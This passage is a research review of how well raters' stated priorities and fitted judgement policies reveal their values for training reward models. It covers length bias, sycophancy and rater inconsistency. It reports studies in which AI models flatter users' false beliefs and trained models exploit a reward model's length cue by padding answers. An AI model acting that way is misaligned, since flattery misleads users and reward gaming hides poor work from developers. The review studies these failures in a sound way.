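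The text proxies may be at fault, however. The proxy for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words, so a wrong date raises it as much as a right one. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening answer had done on each attribute, which let Chen and colleagues check the proxies against people's perceptions. The factuality proxy had a standardised association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. Warnings and caveats were unrelated to perceived safety.

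Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with their two other measures of each attribute: the lens composite of all 12 features, and the profile of the AI model that wrote the answer, based on other participants' ratings. Each participant's measures came from people in the other half of the sample, so her own perceptions could not influence them. Someone who values safety may also report seeing more of it, so they removed the part of each person's perceptions that her stated priorities predicted.

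| How the attribute was measured | Average γ, measured alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Profile from other participants' perceptions | 0.93 | 0.85 |

With profiles, stated priorities do predict scores. People who said they cared about factuality gave relatively higher scores to AI models that others found factual. The difference of 0.85 between profiles and proxies is unlikely to be due to chance, although its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.16 to 1.12 when Chen and colleagues repeated the whole construction on resampled participants. The lens composite falls between the two but is not statistically distinguishable from either. A γ of 0.85 is small on a 100-point scale where the median gap between the best and worst opening answers in a conversation was 52 points.

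General quality could have produced this result. When people find an AI model factual, they usually also find it helpful and fluent, and the seven profiles have an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 AI models. If the profiles measured only general quality, it should not matter which profile goes with which priority. Chen and colleagues tested this by mismatching them, for instance by pairing each participant's priority for one attribute with the profile for another. Across six such arrangements, γ averaged −0.06 and was at most 0.28, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs. When they instead subtracted general quality from the profiles, the remaining differences still gave a γ of 0.29.

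Participants' priorities therefore carry some information about specific attributes. But the profiles describe AI models, not single answers, so a developer could use the priorities only to choose a model for a user. Chen and colleagues planned the test with text proxies, and the profiles as a secondary check, before fitting any model of the outcomes. They decided to compare all three measures only later, and they never registered their plan publicly, so the comparison needs to be confirmed on a new dataset.

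### Requests and reasons

PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences of feedback on each conversation, and some complained about length. Using rules to detect these comments, Chen and colleagues found that 7 per cent of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about three-quarters of the detected requests were real, but that the rules had missed roughly four in five of the real ones.

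Even this crude measure was correlated with the weight on length. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues looked at the participant's other conversations and calculated the share with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. Each additional unit of this score went with a weight on length 6.16 points lower. A participant who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight about 1.2 points lower than someone who made no such requests. When they counted only requests from earlier conversations, the effect was smaller, at 3.50 points per unit, but still clear.

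Raters' requests showed no detectable link with the weight they gave length in the same conversation. This is odd if a request simply describes the rater's policy. Perhaps people ask for more detail when every answer is short, so there is little difference in length to reward.

A request for shorter answers is also a stated preference, and these requests did predict how much weight participants gave to length. In the same regression, the requests kept nearly all of their effect, while the relative priorities added nothing detectable. Some stated preferences therefore do predict how people judge, although what participants said about factuality did not predict their weight on length. The absolute importance ratings did add something, mainly because people who wanted AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Chen and colleagues had not expected this result and do not explain it.

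Participants also rated reasons for choosing their favourite answer, such as that it was factual or well written, and these reasons closely matched their perceptions of the answer. The standardised association between a reason and the perceived quality it named was 0.55, compared with 0.03 for the matching text proxy and 0.05 for length when Chen and colleagues considered the features alone. The reasons were also specific, in that participants who cited creativity had usually rated the answer as creative, whatever they thought of its other qualities.

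That is weaker evidence of self-insight than it looks. Participants gave the reasons and the perceptions together, after the conversation, on similarly worded scales. Someone who has just rated an answer highly for factuality is unlikely to deny that factuality mattered. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues showing that people can explain choices they did not make. A developer can learn from the reasons what a rater thought of an answer, but not which features of the text made her think it.

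### Too little data about each person

Chen and colleagues estimated that participants' stable weights on length average 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of each participant's own spread of scores. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven prefers the shorter of two otherwise equal answers.

The data are too limited to identify which people give a feature more weight than others do. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves, estimated the person's weights from each half, and checked whether people with a high weight in one half also had a high weight in the other. The correlation, averaged over the features, was 0.021. They then simulated participants whose weights differed as much as the fitted model implied, and found correlations between 0.006 and 0.044. Real differences of this size would therefore be almost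 undetectable with a median of six conversations per person. The stated reasons were far more repeatable, at 0.55 to 0.76, though some of that consistency comes from people's habits in using a scale.

The evidence for stable differences also depends on the statistical model. A cruder method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length wide enough to include the possibility of no difference.

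For the practical test, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a participant would score higher in a conversation the model had not seen. A pooled model with no personal information was right in 65.8 per cent of pairs. They then added one kind of information at a time.

| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, applied to text features | −0.23 |
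| Add stated priorities, applied to profiles | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add reasons from other conversations | −0.17 |
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add personal weights on text features | −0.02 |
| Add personal taste for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding the best personal information corrects about one prediction per thousand pairs, while a better model of the average participant corrects eleven. Of the two gains of 0.13, only the one from written feedback has a 95 per cent interval entirely above zero, and that interval is not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Extra information can lower accuracy because each added weight also fits chance patterns in the training data.

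Chen and colleagues had expected a person's other judgements to improve predictions more than their stated priorities. Only one of six direct comparisons clearly supported this, and in that case mainly because the stated priorities had made the predictions worse. In this dataset, then, people's judgements were hardly more useful than their stated priorities, which fits the small advantage of personal weights in PRISM-X. Personal weights did slightly improve predictions of the scores themselves, which could help a developer who needs to know how high a rating will be and not only how responses will rank.

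### Readers and their tastes

Judgements might be more useful when each reader makes more of them. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 choices from each of 60 readers, who picked the better of two passages of about 150 words. The passages came from old and modern fiction, poetry, a writing forum and workshop stories. A language model had written one of the passages in 600 of the 2,000 pairs. Before choosing, the readers answered questions about how much they read, which genres they enjoyed and how important 12 qualities were to them, including original style and rich characters.

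Three readers judged each pair, and their average agreement was only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 90 of a reader's choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been tested. The model predicted 75.8 per cent of the choices correctly. The same method predicted the majority's choice in 67.7 per cent of pairs.

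The first figure is probably too high, so the comparison probably favours personal models too strongly. Chung and colleagues trained each model for ten rounds and used the test pairs to choose the best round. This matters a great deal with only ten test pairs, because a model that guessed at random in ten independent rounds would average about 74 per cent in its best one. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but nobody can tell from the result by how much. The majority model had about 200 test pairs each time, so picking the best round gains little.

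Chung and colleagues trained models on data from many readers at once, with each reader's survey answers as an additional input. The answers contained some relevant information, but these models did not reliably beat ones trained only on a single reader's choices.

Part of the reason may be the survey questions. A reader can truthfully say that a gripping plot is very important in a novel, but a 150-word passage has hardly any plot. Although Chung and colleagues deliberately left out qualities that appear only in longer texts, the survey still covered several of them. Answers about those qualities could not have predicted the readers' choices, however well the readers knew their own taste.

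### Why the two can differ

Poor insight is the most familiar explanation for a gap between what people say they value and what they reward, but neither dataset tests it well. PRISM participants did not rate the importance of length before the conversations, so they could not have misreported it. The requests suggest some people knew what they wanted. Morris and colleagues found that people could accurately report how much weight they gave to attributes they could see listed. People may know much less about cues they never put into words, such as formatting, or about how length affects their sense that an answer is factual. To test that, a researcher would have to ask raters about those cues and then vary them.

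Poor measurement is the better-supported explanation. When Chen and colleagues replaced word counts with other people's perceptions, a link appeared between participants' stated priorities and their scores, although the statements and scores stayed the same. The profiles are closer than the proxies to what people perceive, but they also average over many raters and answers, which removes noise. The lens composites might have separated these two effects, because they vary from one answer to the next and are meant to capture perception. However, they predicted new perceptions too weakly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.12.

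What people reward also depends on the conversation. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, and it rose with the length of the prompt. The penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller on controversial topics, where people may accept that an AI model should not take sides. An importance score is a single number given in advance for all of these situations, so it can summarize someone's priorities fairly and still fit a particular conversation badly.

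Even when a rater knows her policy perfectly, unreliable estimates of her weights can hide the match between her report and her judgments. If estimates from two halves of the rating histories correlate at 0.021, a standard formula in test theory gives a reliability of about 0.04 for the full history. The highest correlation that a perfect self-report could have with the estimated weights is the square root of that reliability, or about 0.2. A developer who compared PRISM participants' reports with their individually estimated weights would therefore find almost no self-insight, however well the participants knew their own policies.

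This cannot fully explain the missing link with text proxies. The test of γ pools everyone's scores instead of first estimating each person's weights, so noise in the scores makes γ less certain but does not pull it towards zero. The interval was still narrow enough to rule out a large average effect. Errors in the proxies do pull γ towards zero, which again suggests a measurement problem.

How developers word a question may matter as much as whether they ask raters or observe them. Someone who rates "informative" at 90 has not said whether she wants 50 words or 500. A better question, and an easy one to ask, would be whether the answers she has just read were too long. In PRISM, such comments were the only personal information that detectably improved predictions of raters' choices, though only by about one pair in a thousand.

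## Does a fitted policy show raters' values or their biases?

The rater in the eight-case example gives long responses higher scores, although she said length hardly matters to her. Her weight on length shows how length affected her scores, but not whether she would want an AI system to write longer responses.

One test is endorsement, meaning whether a rater would still want a response's length to affect her scores after learning that it does. If she would, the weight on length reflects a value, and if she would rather remove the influence, it reflects a bias. But endorsement is hard to measure, and most studies of bias in human feedback rely on the researchers' own view of what raters should reward.

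### Three explanations for a weight on length

The rater may like length for itself. She may instead value information, which longer responses usually contain more of. Or she may want information but judge it by length, so padding raises the scores she gives as much as facts do. In ordinary data, all three can produce the same weight on length.

Suppose a researcher makes two versions of a 100-word response. One has 200 words but no new information, and the other has 100 words and twice the information. The researcher later tells the rater which version was padded.

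| What drives her scores | Score for the padded version | Score for the denser version | After she learns about the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values length for itself | Higher | No change | Keeps the higher score |
| She values information and notices it | No change | Higher | No change |
| She values information but judges it by length | Higher | No change | Withdraws the extra points |

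The edits alone are enough to identify a rater who rewards information, but not to distinguish a rater who values length from one who mistakes it for substance, because those two respond the same way until they learn about the padding.

Judging by length can be a sensible shortcut, since close reading takes time and longer responses often contain more information. It becomes a problem when a developer trains an AI system on a reward learned from those judgments.

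*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attempts a similar separation for AI judges. It divides a response's appeal into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that don't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Some of its test responses came from a model told to fill the text with trivial information. People may react to such padding differently than AI judges do.

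### Agreement, assertiveness and length

In 2023 three groups found that human feedback rewarded traits that developers had not meant to encourage. One was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or less assertive. They then used these comparisons to predict which response crowd workers had picked, using Bayesian logistic regression. This method starts by assuming that every feature's weight is close to zero and moves each weight only as far as the data justify.

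The regression predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out picks, about as many as a neural preference model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points.

A weight on agreement with the user could mean that raters like flattery or that users are often right. Sharma and colleagues therefore collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowd workers to choose between a response that corrected the misconception and one that argued for it persuasively. Workers tended to pick the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so enjoying flattery cannot explain their choices. They also had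 no internet access, and some probably just found the false argument convincing. The test was unusually hard because a preference model had selected each false argument as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in AI responses and another group score the same responses from 1 to 5. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have missed the factual errors or not minded them.

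Hosking and colleagues gave AI models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. This is better evidence of bias than a regression weight, because whether a response contains a factual error has a correct answer, and assertiveness made the workers worse at judging it.

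The same study found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence of bias. Raters may think responses are better because they sound assertive, or good responses may tend to sound more assertive.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied response length through correlations and comparisons between responses of similar length. They did not fit a rater policy. In WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions, raters picked the longer answer only 55.7 per cent of the time. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on those picks, its rewards for different answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

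They then trained a language model on that reward, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2 per cent of the gain in reward came from higher rewards at a given length, and the rest came from longer answers. A reward model can therefore depend on a cue much more than its raters did, so a developer should not infer the raters' values, or even their biases, directly from the finished model.

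### What newer studies add

Later work suggests that these influences are real but less uniform than the early results implied. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, and reports that length alone predicts choices poorly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some recent reward models penalise verbosity, which it describes as overcorrection.

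Research on sycophancy has changed more. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table gives the chance that the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim minus the chance that it agreed less, in percentage points. Their paper uses LMArena's older name, Chatbot Arena.

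| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters favoured agreement much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested. Part of the weight on agreement in Sharma and colleagues' 2023 regression on that dataset may therefore reflect justified agreement. LMArena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating task affects these preferences, since LMArena's voters judge as users, while Community Alignment sampled raters across five countries to study diverse values.

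These margins don't hold other cues fixed, so an agreeable response may have won because it was also longer or more polite. An AI model also labelled which claims were valid. In a check on 299 examples, its labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but they still reflect the researchers' standard of when a user deserves correction.

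### Treating the reward model as the rater

A researcher can also fit a policy to a reward model's scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with a reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled the responses on 19 features: two targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoilers", which the model's developers had not intended it to learn. A regression with a separate constant for each prompt then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward.

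Revel and colleagues compared this model with an earlier version that had not yet been trained on HH-RLHF. Training on human judgements raised the weight on harmlessness, a target, from −0.85 to 2.09 points. It also reduced the weight on eloquence, one of the spoilers, from 1.40 to 0.81, but did not remove it.

The final model still ranked 26 per cent of the pairs differently from the raters. Some of these may be the raters' mistakes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 86 per cent of the pairs that the reward model ranked as they did both before and after training, but on only 34 per cent of those it ranked differently both times. GPT-4 and the reward model could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove the raters wrong.

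Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1 per cent of the dataset in a different tone while keeping its meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell by about three percentage points. Only changes in positivity had a significant effect. The odds that the model would switch to the wrong ranking rose by 13 per cent when the preferred response became less positive and by 12 per cent when the rejected response became more positive.

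The regression does not identify which features are spoilers. According to the preprint of *SEAL* (2024), the team chose them by trial and error and by manually reviewing the data. The published paper lists eloquence and positive sentiment as spoilers, but elsewhere describes both as desirable traits that the model had learned to reward. Someone who values good writing could reasonably call eloquence a target.

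### Why more judgements don't settle the question

Suppose a developer had unlimited scores from the rater and knew that her weight on length was exactly 7.75. We can write that weight as the sum of what she values, v, and a bias, b:

7.75 = v + b

An estimate of 7.75 is consistent with a value of 7.75 and no bias, a value of 0 and a bias of 7.75, or a value of −5 and a bias of 12.75. More scores can make the estimate more precise, but they don't determine how much of it is value and how much is bias.

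*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this point. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what she does. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is at least one planner that makes a compatible pair, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

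Three pairs therefore fit everything a rater does:

- She wants to make exactly the judgements she makes, and she acts on what she wants.
- She wants the exact opposite, and she always does what she wants least.
- She wants nothing, and her judgements are pure habit.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. These three explanations are all close to the minimum length, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A believable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that account makes the program hardly any longer,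 so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

The proofs assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the believable account is more complex than the absurd ones.

In their example, a poker player named Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that his hand is better than hers. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both explain her call.

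More evidence could help. If Alice knew that Bob's cards were weak, she would call to win the money but fold to charm him. But inferring her goal from her choice requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. People make these assumptions whenever they recognise one another's mistakes, and since they often agree about those mistakes, they must share many of the assumptions.

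Reward modelling already makes an assumption about how to separate a rater's values from her biases. One derivation of the Bradley-Terry model treats her errors as random noise around a fixed true value, so every systematic influence on her picks counts as value. This sets b to zero in the equation above. Armstrong and Mindermann consider that kind of assumption too strong, because people's errors are often systematic.

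A weaker assumption can still be useful. Few people would dispute that raters who look for factual errors want to find the real ones. Under that assumption, the comparison by Hosking and colleagues shows that the effect of assertiveness is a mistake. The theorem shows that a developer needs some assumption of this kind, but not that the necessary assumptions are numerous or controversial. Uncontroversial assumptions are harder to find for a cue like length, because there is no correct length for a condolence letter.

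### When statements may be a better guide

Behaviour is least reliable as evidence of what people value when they act on impulse. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two systems, one impulsive and one reflective. The platform's only goal is to make users happy, but it can observe only their engagement, such as how long they stay.

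In a simplified version, impulse keeps the user scrolling after each item with probability p. Otherwise she stops to think, and decides to continue with probability q. Her overall chance of continuing is:

p + (1 − p)q

Suppose one feed has a p of 0.2 and a q of 0.875, while another has a p of 0.8 and a q of 0.5. Both have a 0.9 chance of continuing and an average session of ten items. But when users of the second feed stop to think, they want to leave half the time. The platform cannot use session lengths to tell the feeds apart, and it could lengthen sessions by making either feed more valuable or harder to put down. Kleinberg and his colleagues show that more engagement can make users better or worse off, depending on how the content changes.

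*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with those they would have seen in reverse chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotional content and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said this content made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Re-ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced angry and hostile content, but may also have shown users more views they already agreed with.

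The users' answers, which Milli and colleagues call stated preferences, were about specific tweets, so they are observed judgements. The experiment therefore contrasts quick reactions with considered judgements more than it contrasts behaviour with general statements. A paid rater who reads two responses and decides which is better resembles a user answering the survey, not one who clicks on an angry tweet. The evidence against engagement is a good reason not to train a reward model on clicks or time spent, but a much weaker reason to distrust considered ratings.

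Considered ratings can still be wrong, because reflection may restrain an impulse but cannot supply information the rater lacks. In the study of assertiveness, crowd workers who were looking for errors still missed more of them when the text was confident.

### Varying one cue at a time

Changing one cue while keeping the others fixed is the most direct way to learn what moves a judgement. It avoids mistaking one cue's effect for another's, which can happen when a regression omits a correlated cue. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to make such edits. For example, it prompts the model for a vaguer response, then for a more precise version of that response with about the same length.

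Such edits usually change more than one thing. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent of responses, so the researchers had to exclude refusals from the comparison.

The researcher also decides what should stay fixed and which effects count as errors. *One Bias After Another* uses school maths problems, which can have both short and long correct solutions. Its standard is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. Under this standard, rewarding padding is an error, but so is favouring the more concise of two correct solutions, a preference many teachers would endorse.

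### Asking raters about their own weights

The rater herself seems the obvious person to ask about what she values. A researcher could tell the rater in the eight-case example that length raises her scores by up to 15.5 points, show her pairs in which length decided the outcome, and ask which of those judgements she wants to keep. Her answer could mean that a suspected bias counts as a value, or the reverse.

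None of the studies of AI feedback described here asked raters to review their fitted weights. A rater can sensibly review a weight only if the estimate is accurate. In PRISM, estimates from two halves of a person's history barely correlated, so participants would have been reviewing mostly noise. People can also defend choices they never made, as Johansson's experiment showed, so a careful study would include some false weights and check whether raters reject them.

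A conversation can also change how people view their own reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An explanation of why length is bad could similarly persuade a rater to reject a weight she would otherwise have kept.

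The wording of the question put to raters matters especially for sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. If a developer asked those people whether they endorsed the responses, they would say yes, and the developer would mistake their bias for a value. They might answer differently if asked whether an AI system should agree with them when they are wrong.

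Whether raters endorse their judgments also doesn't settle what an AI system should do. If LMArena's users stood by their votes against refusals, a developer could still overrule them for safety reasons, but the developer would then be choosing whose values to follow rather than correcting a bias.

### Removing the weights that fail

Once someone has rejected the weight on a cue, the developer can subtract that cue's contribution from the reward, or rebalance the data so that raters' picks no longer favour it. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the data by discarding pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this seems to have removed most of what the reward model had learned, as its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, accuracy also fell, but the reward model seems to have learned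 something better, because the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers and beat the standard version in 57 per cent of simulated comparisons.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. When several cues raise the reward, blocking one makes training favor the others more strongly.

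Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference may appear only in what the newly trained system writes. They also surveyed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had worked. They recommend measuring several cues in the trained system's output, so a developer who removes a bias toward length should also check for biases toward confidence and sycophancy.

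They define success in terms of a "true reward" that separates relevant features from spurious ones. They acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify that separation, so someone still has to decide that length, for example, is spurious.

### Combining statements with judgements

A developer can also use a general statement to correct a model of judgements without removing any particular weight. Sharma and colleagues had the preference model behind Claude 2 pick the best of several responses, with and without a short exchange added before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. With the exchange, the model consistently picked less sycophantic responses.

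In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 responses from it to each misconception. The modified preference model chose truthful responses somewhat more often than the original did, but both fell well short of an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, the original chose sycophantic responses about 75 per cent of the time. The ideal judge did so about 25 per cent of the time, presumably because there was no truthful response to choose in those cases.

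The researchers wrote the request for truth, so this experiment shows that a statement can steer a preference model, but not that the statement represented what the raters wanted. A developer could instead collect such statements from the raters. PRISM participants' written comments improved predictions of their choices only slightly, but that test measured how well the comments predicted more of the same behaviour. If the behaviour is biased, a statement that corrects the bias should make those predictions worse. In a better test, raters would have the time and the facts to check each response, then say whether they prefer the responses chosen with their statements or without them.

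## How far does rater inconsistency limit what can be recovered?

The rater in the eight-case example might score the same response 68 on Monday and 59 on Thursday. A policy that assigns the response one score must be wrong about at least one of those ratings. How much this matters depends on why the ratings differ.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Labels can conflict because raters disagree with one another or because one rater is inconsistent. A rater can make random errors, such as misreading a line, drift in a particular direction when she is tired or upset, or change her mind.

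| Source of the conflict | Effect on the fitted policy | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | A pooled model describes an average that may fit nobody | Yes, if each rater gives enough to fit her own weights |
| One rater varies at random | The weights become less certain, and weights fitted to picks also shrink | They reduce the uncertainty but not the shrinkage |
| Fatigue or mood shifts her judgements | The weights move towards those she uses when tired or upset | No, if they come from the same conditions |
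| She changes her mind | The weights fall between her old and new policies | Only labels from after the change |

Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 10 when she is fresh. Late in a session she checks facts less carefully, and the weight drops to 4. If she makes 30 per cent of her judgements while tired, and sees the same mix of responses throughout, a regression will estimate the weight at about 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. More judgements under the same conditions will make that estimate more precise but won't move it towards 10.

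A tired rater who marks everything five points lower does less harm. If the responses come in random order, her low scores reduce the constant in the regression but don't bias the weights. If she compares two responses instead, both lose the same five points, so the comparison doesn't change.

### What random error does to the weights

When a regression uses scores, random error does not push the weights up or down on average, but it makes each estimate less certain. For independent cues coded +1 or −1, the standard error of a weight is:

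SE = σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rater's random error, in points, and n is the number of ratings. With 10 points of error, eight ratings give a standard error of 3.5 and 100 ratings give 1.0. After 100 ratings, the rater's weight of 7.75 on length would be clearly different from zero, but her −1.75 on hedging would still be less than two standard errors from zero. Comparing raters takes more data. If two raters' weights on length differ by 3 points, each must score about 90 responses before the difference reaches two standard errors.

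Random error shrinks the weights in a Bradley-Terry model because they are expressed relative to the noise. If a rater's choices become twice as erratic, all her weights halve. The model still ranks responses in the same order, but the predicted chance that an accurate response beats an otherwise similar inaccurate one might fall from 88 to 73 per cent. Differences in reward also shrink, so they have less influence when a developer trains an AI system on them.

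Errors in measuring the cues shrink the estimated weights, whether the rater scores responses or picks between them. Suppose half the responses are accurate, and a language model codes accuracy wrongly in a random 20 per cent of cases. In a regression on scores, the weight on accuracy is then multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.2, so 10 becomes 6. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, some of the lost weight shifts to length, and the rater seems to care more about length than she does. Collecting more ratings does not correct this error, so a developer has to check the coding itself, for example by having people verify a sample.

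### The noise ceiling

Suppose a rater, shown the same pair of responses repeatedly, picks the longer one 90 per cent of the time. The best possible model always predicts the longer one and is right 90 per cent of the time. The highest accuracy any model can reach in predicting inconsistent judgements is called the noise ceiling.

A developer can estimate the ceiling by showing the rater the same pairs twice. Her two picks differ if she chooses the long response first and the short one second, or the reverse:

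2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A rater who departs from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time can give different answers to a repeated question 18 per cent of the time, so it is important to check which rate a study reports.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be below 90 per cent even when a rater's overall disagreement rate is 18 per cent. If she is perfectly consistent on 64 per cent of pairs and guesses on the other 36 per cent, her repeated judgements also disagree 18 per cent of the time. The best model is then right on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 82 per cent of pairs.

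The ceiling applies only to predicting her next pick. A developer could still learn her policy, because with enough picks they could estimate the 90 per cent almost exactly and conclude that she prefers the long response.

When raters give scores, random error limits R². The rater's fitted scores have a variance of about 163. If her random error had a variance of 100, even her exact policy would explain only 163/263 of the variation in her scores, or 62 per cent. The researcher got the same R² from her actual scores, which were much steadier, when the analysis left out length. R² alone therefore can't show whether a rater is erratic or the analysis is missing a cue, but the researcher can find out by having her score the same items again. An erratic rater's two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.62, while a steady rater's would nearly match.

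### Asking the same question for two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in a first experiment and 52 in a second.

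In the second experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three hard pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over the hard pairs when they departed from their usual answer. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, so they rarely saw their choice as a mistake at the time.

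Keswani and several of the same researchers then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with five planned sessions, about two days apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Each session again had 60 choices, but the patients now had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other; in two, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal; and in two, four features favoured each patient.

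Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and least often on the two pairs where seven features favoured the same patient. These figures probably understate the randomness, because the researchers used the same few choices to work out each person's usual answer and to count departures from it. Someone who flipped a coin six times would seem to depart from her more frequent result only 34 per cent of the time on average.

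To measure how difficult each pair was for each person, Keswani and colleagues estimated that person's weights from the pairs that did not repeat, then used them to calculate how close the two patients' totals were. People were less consistent when the totals were closer and if they spread their weight over more features. They were also slightly less consistent if they took longer to answer.

The researchers conclude that instability is not just random noise. But under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a fixed policy and random error would also be less consistent on close calls. Some of the link between difficulty and inconsistency may also come from how they measured difficulty, because erratic people get smaller logistic weights, which make every pair look close. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found a correlation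 of 0.43 between the gap in totals and consistency on the hard pairs.

A rater may also be indifferent between two patients, so her answers can change even though her policy is stable. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) uses a similar kidney task to study indecision, whereas earlier work concentrated on strict preferences. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent to the outcome, so a developer still has to decide what an AI system should do when the rater has no preference.

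### Noise or a new policy?

Both teams also tested whether each person's policy changed between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models for the same person would choose the same patient.

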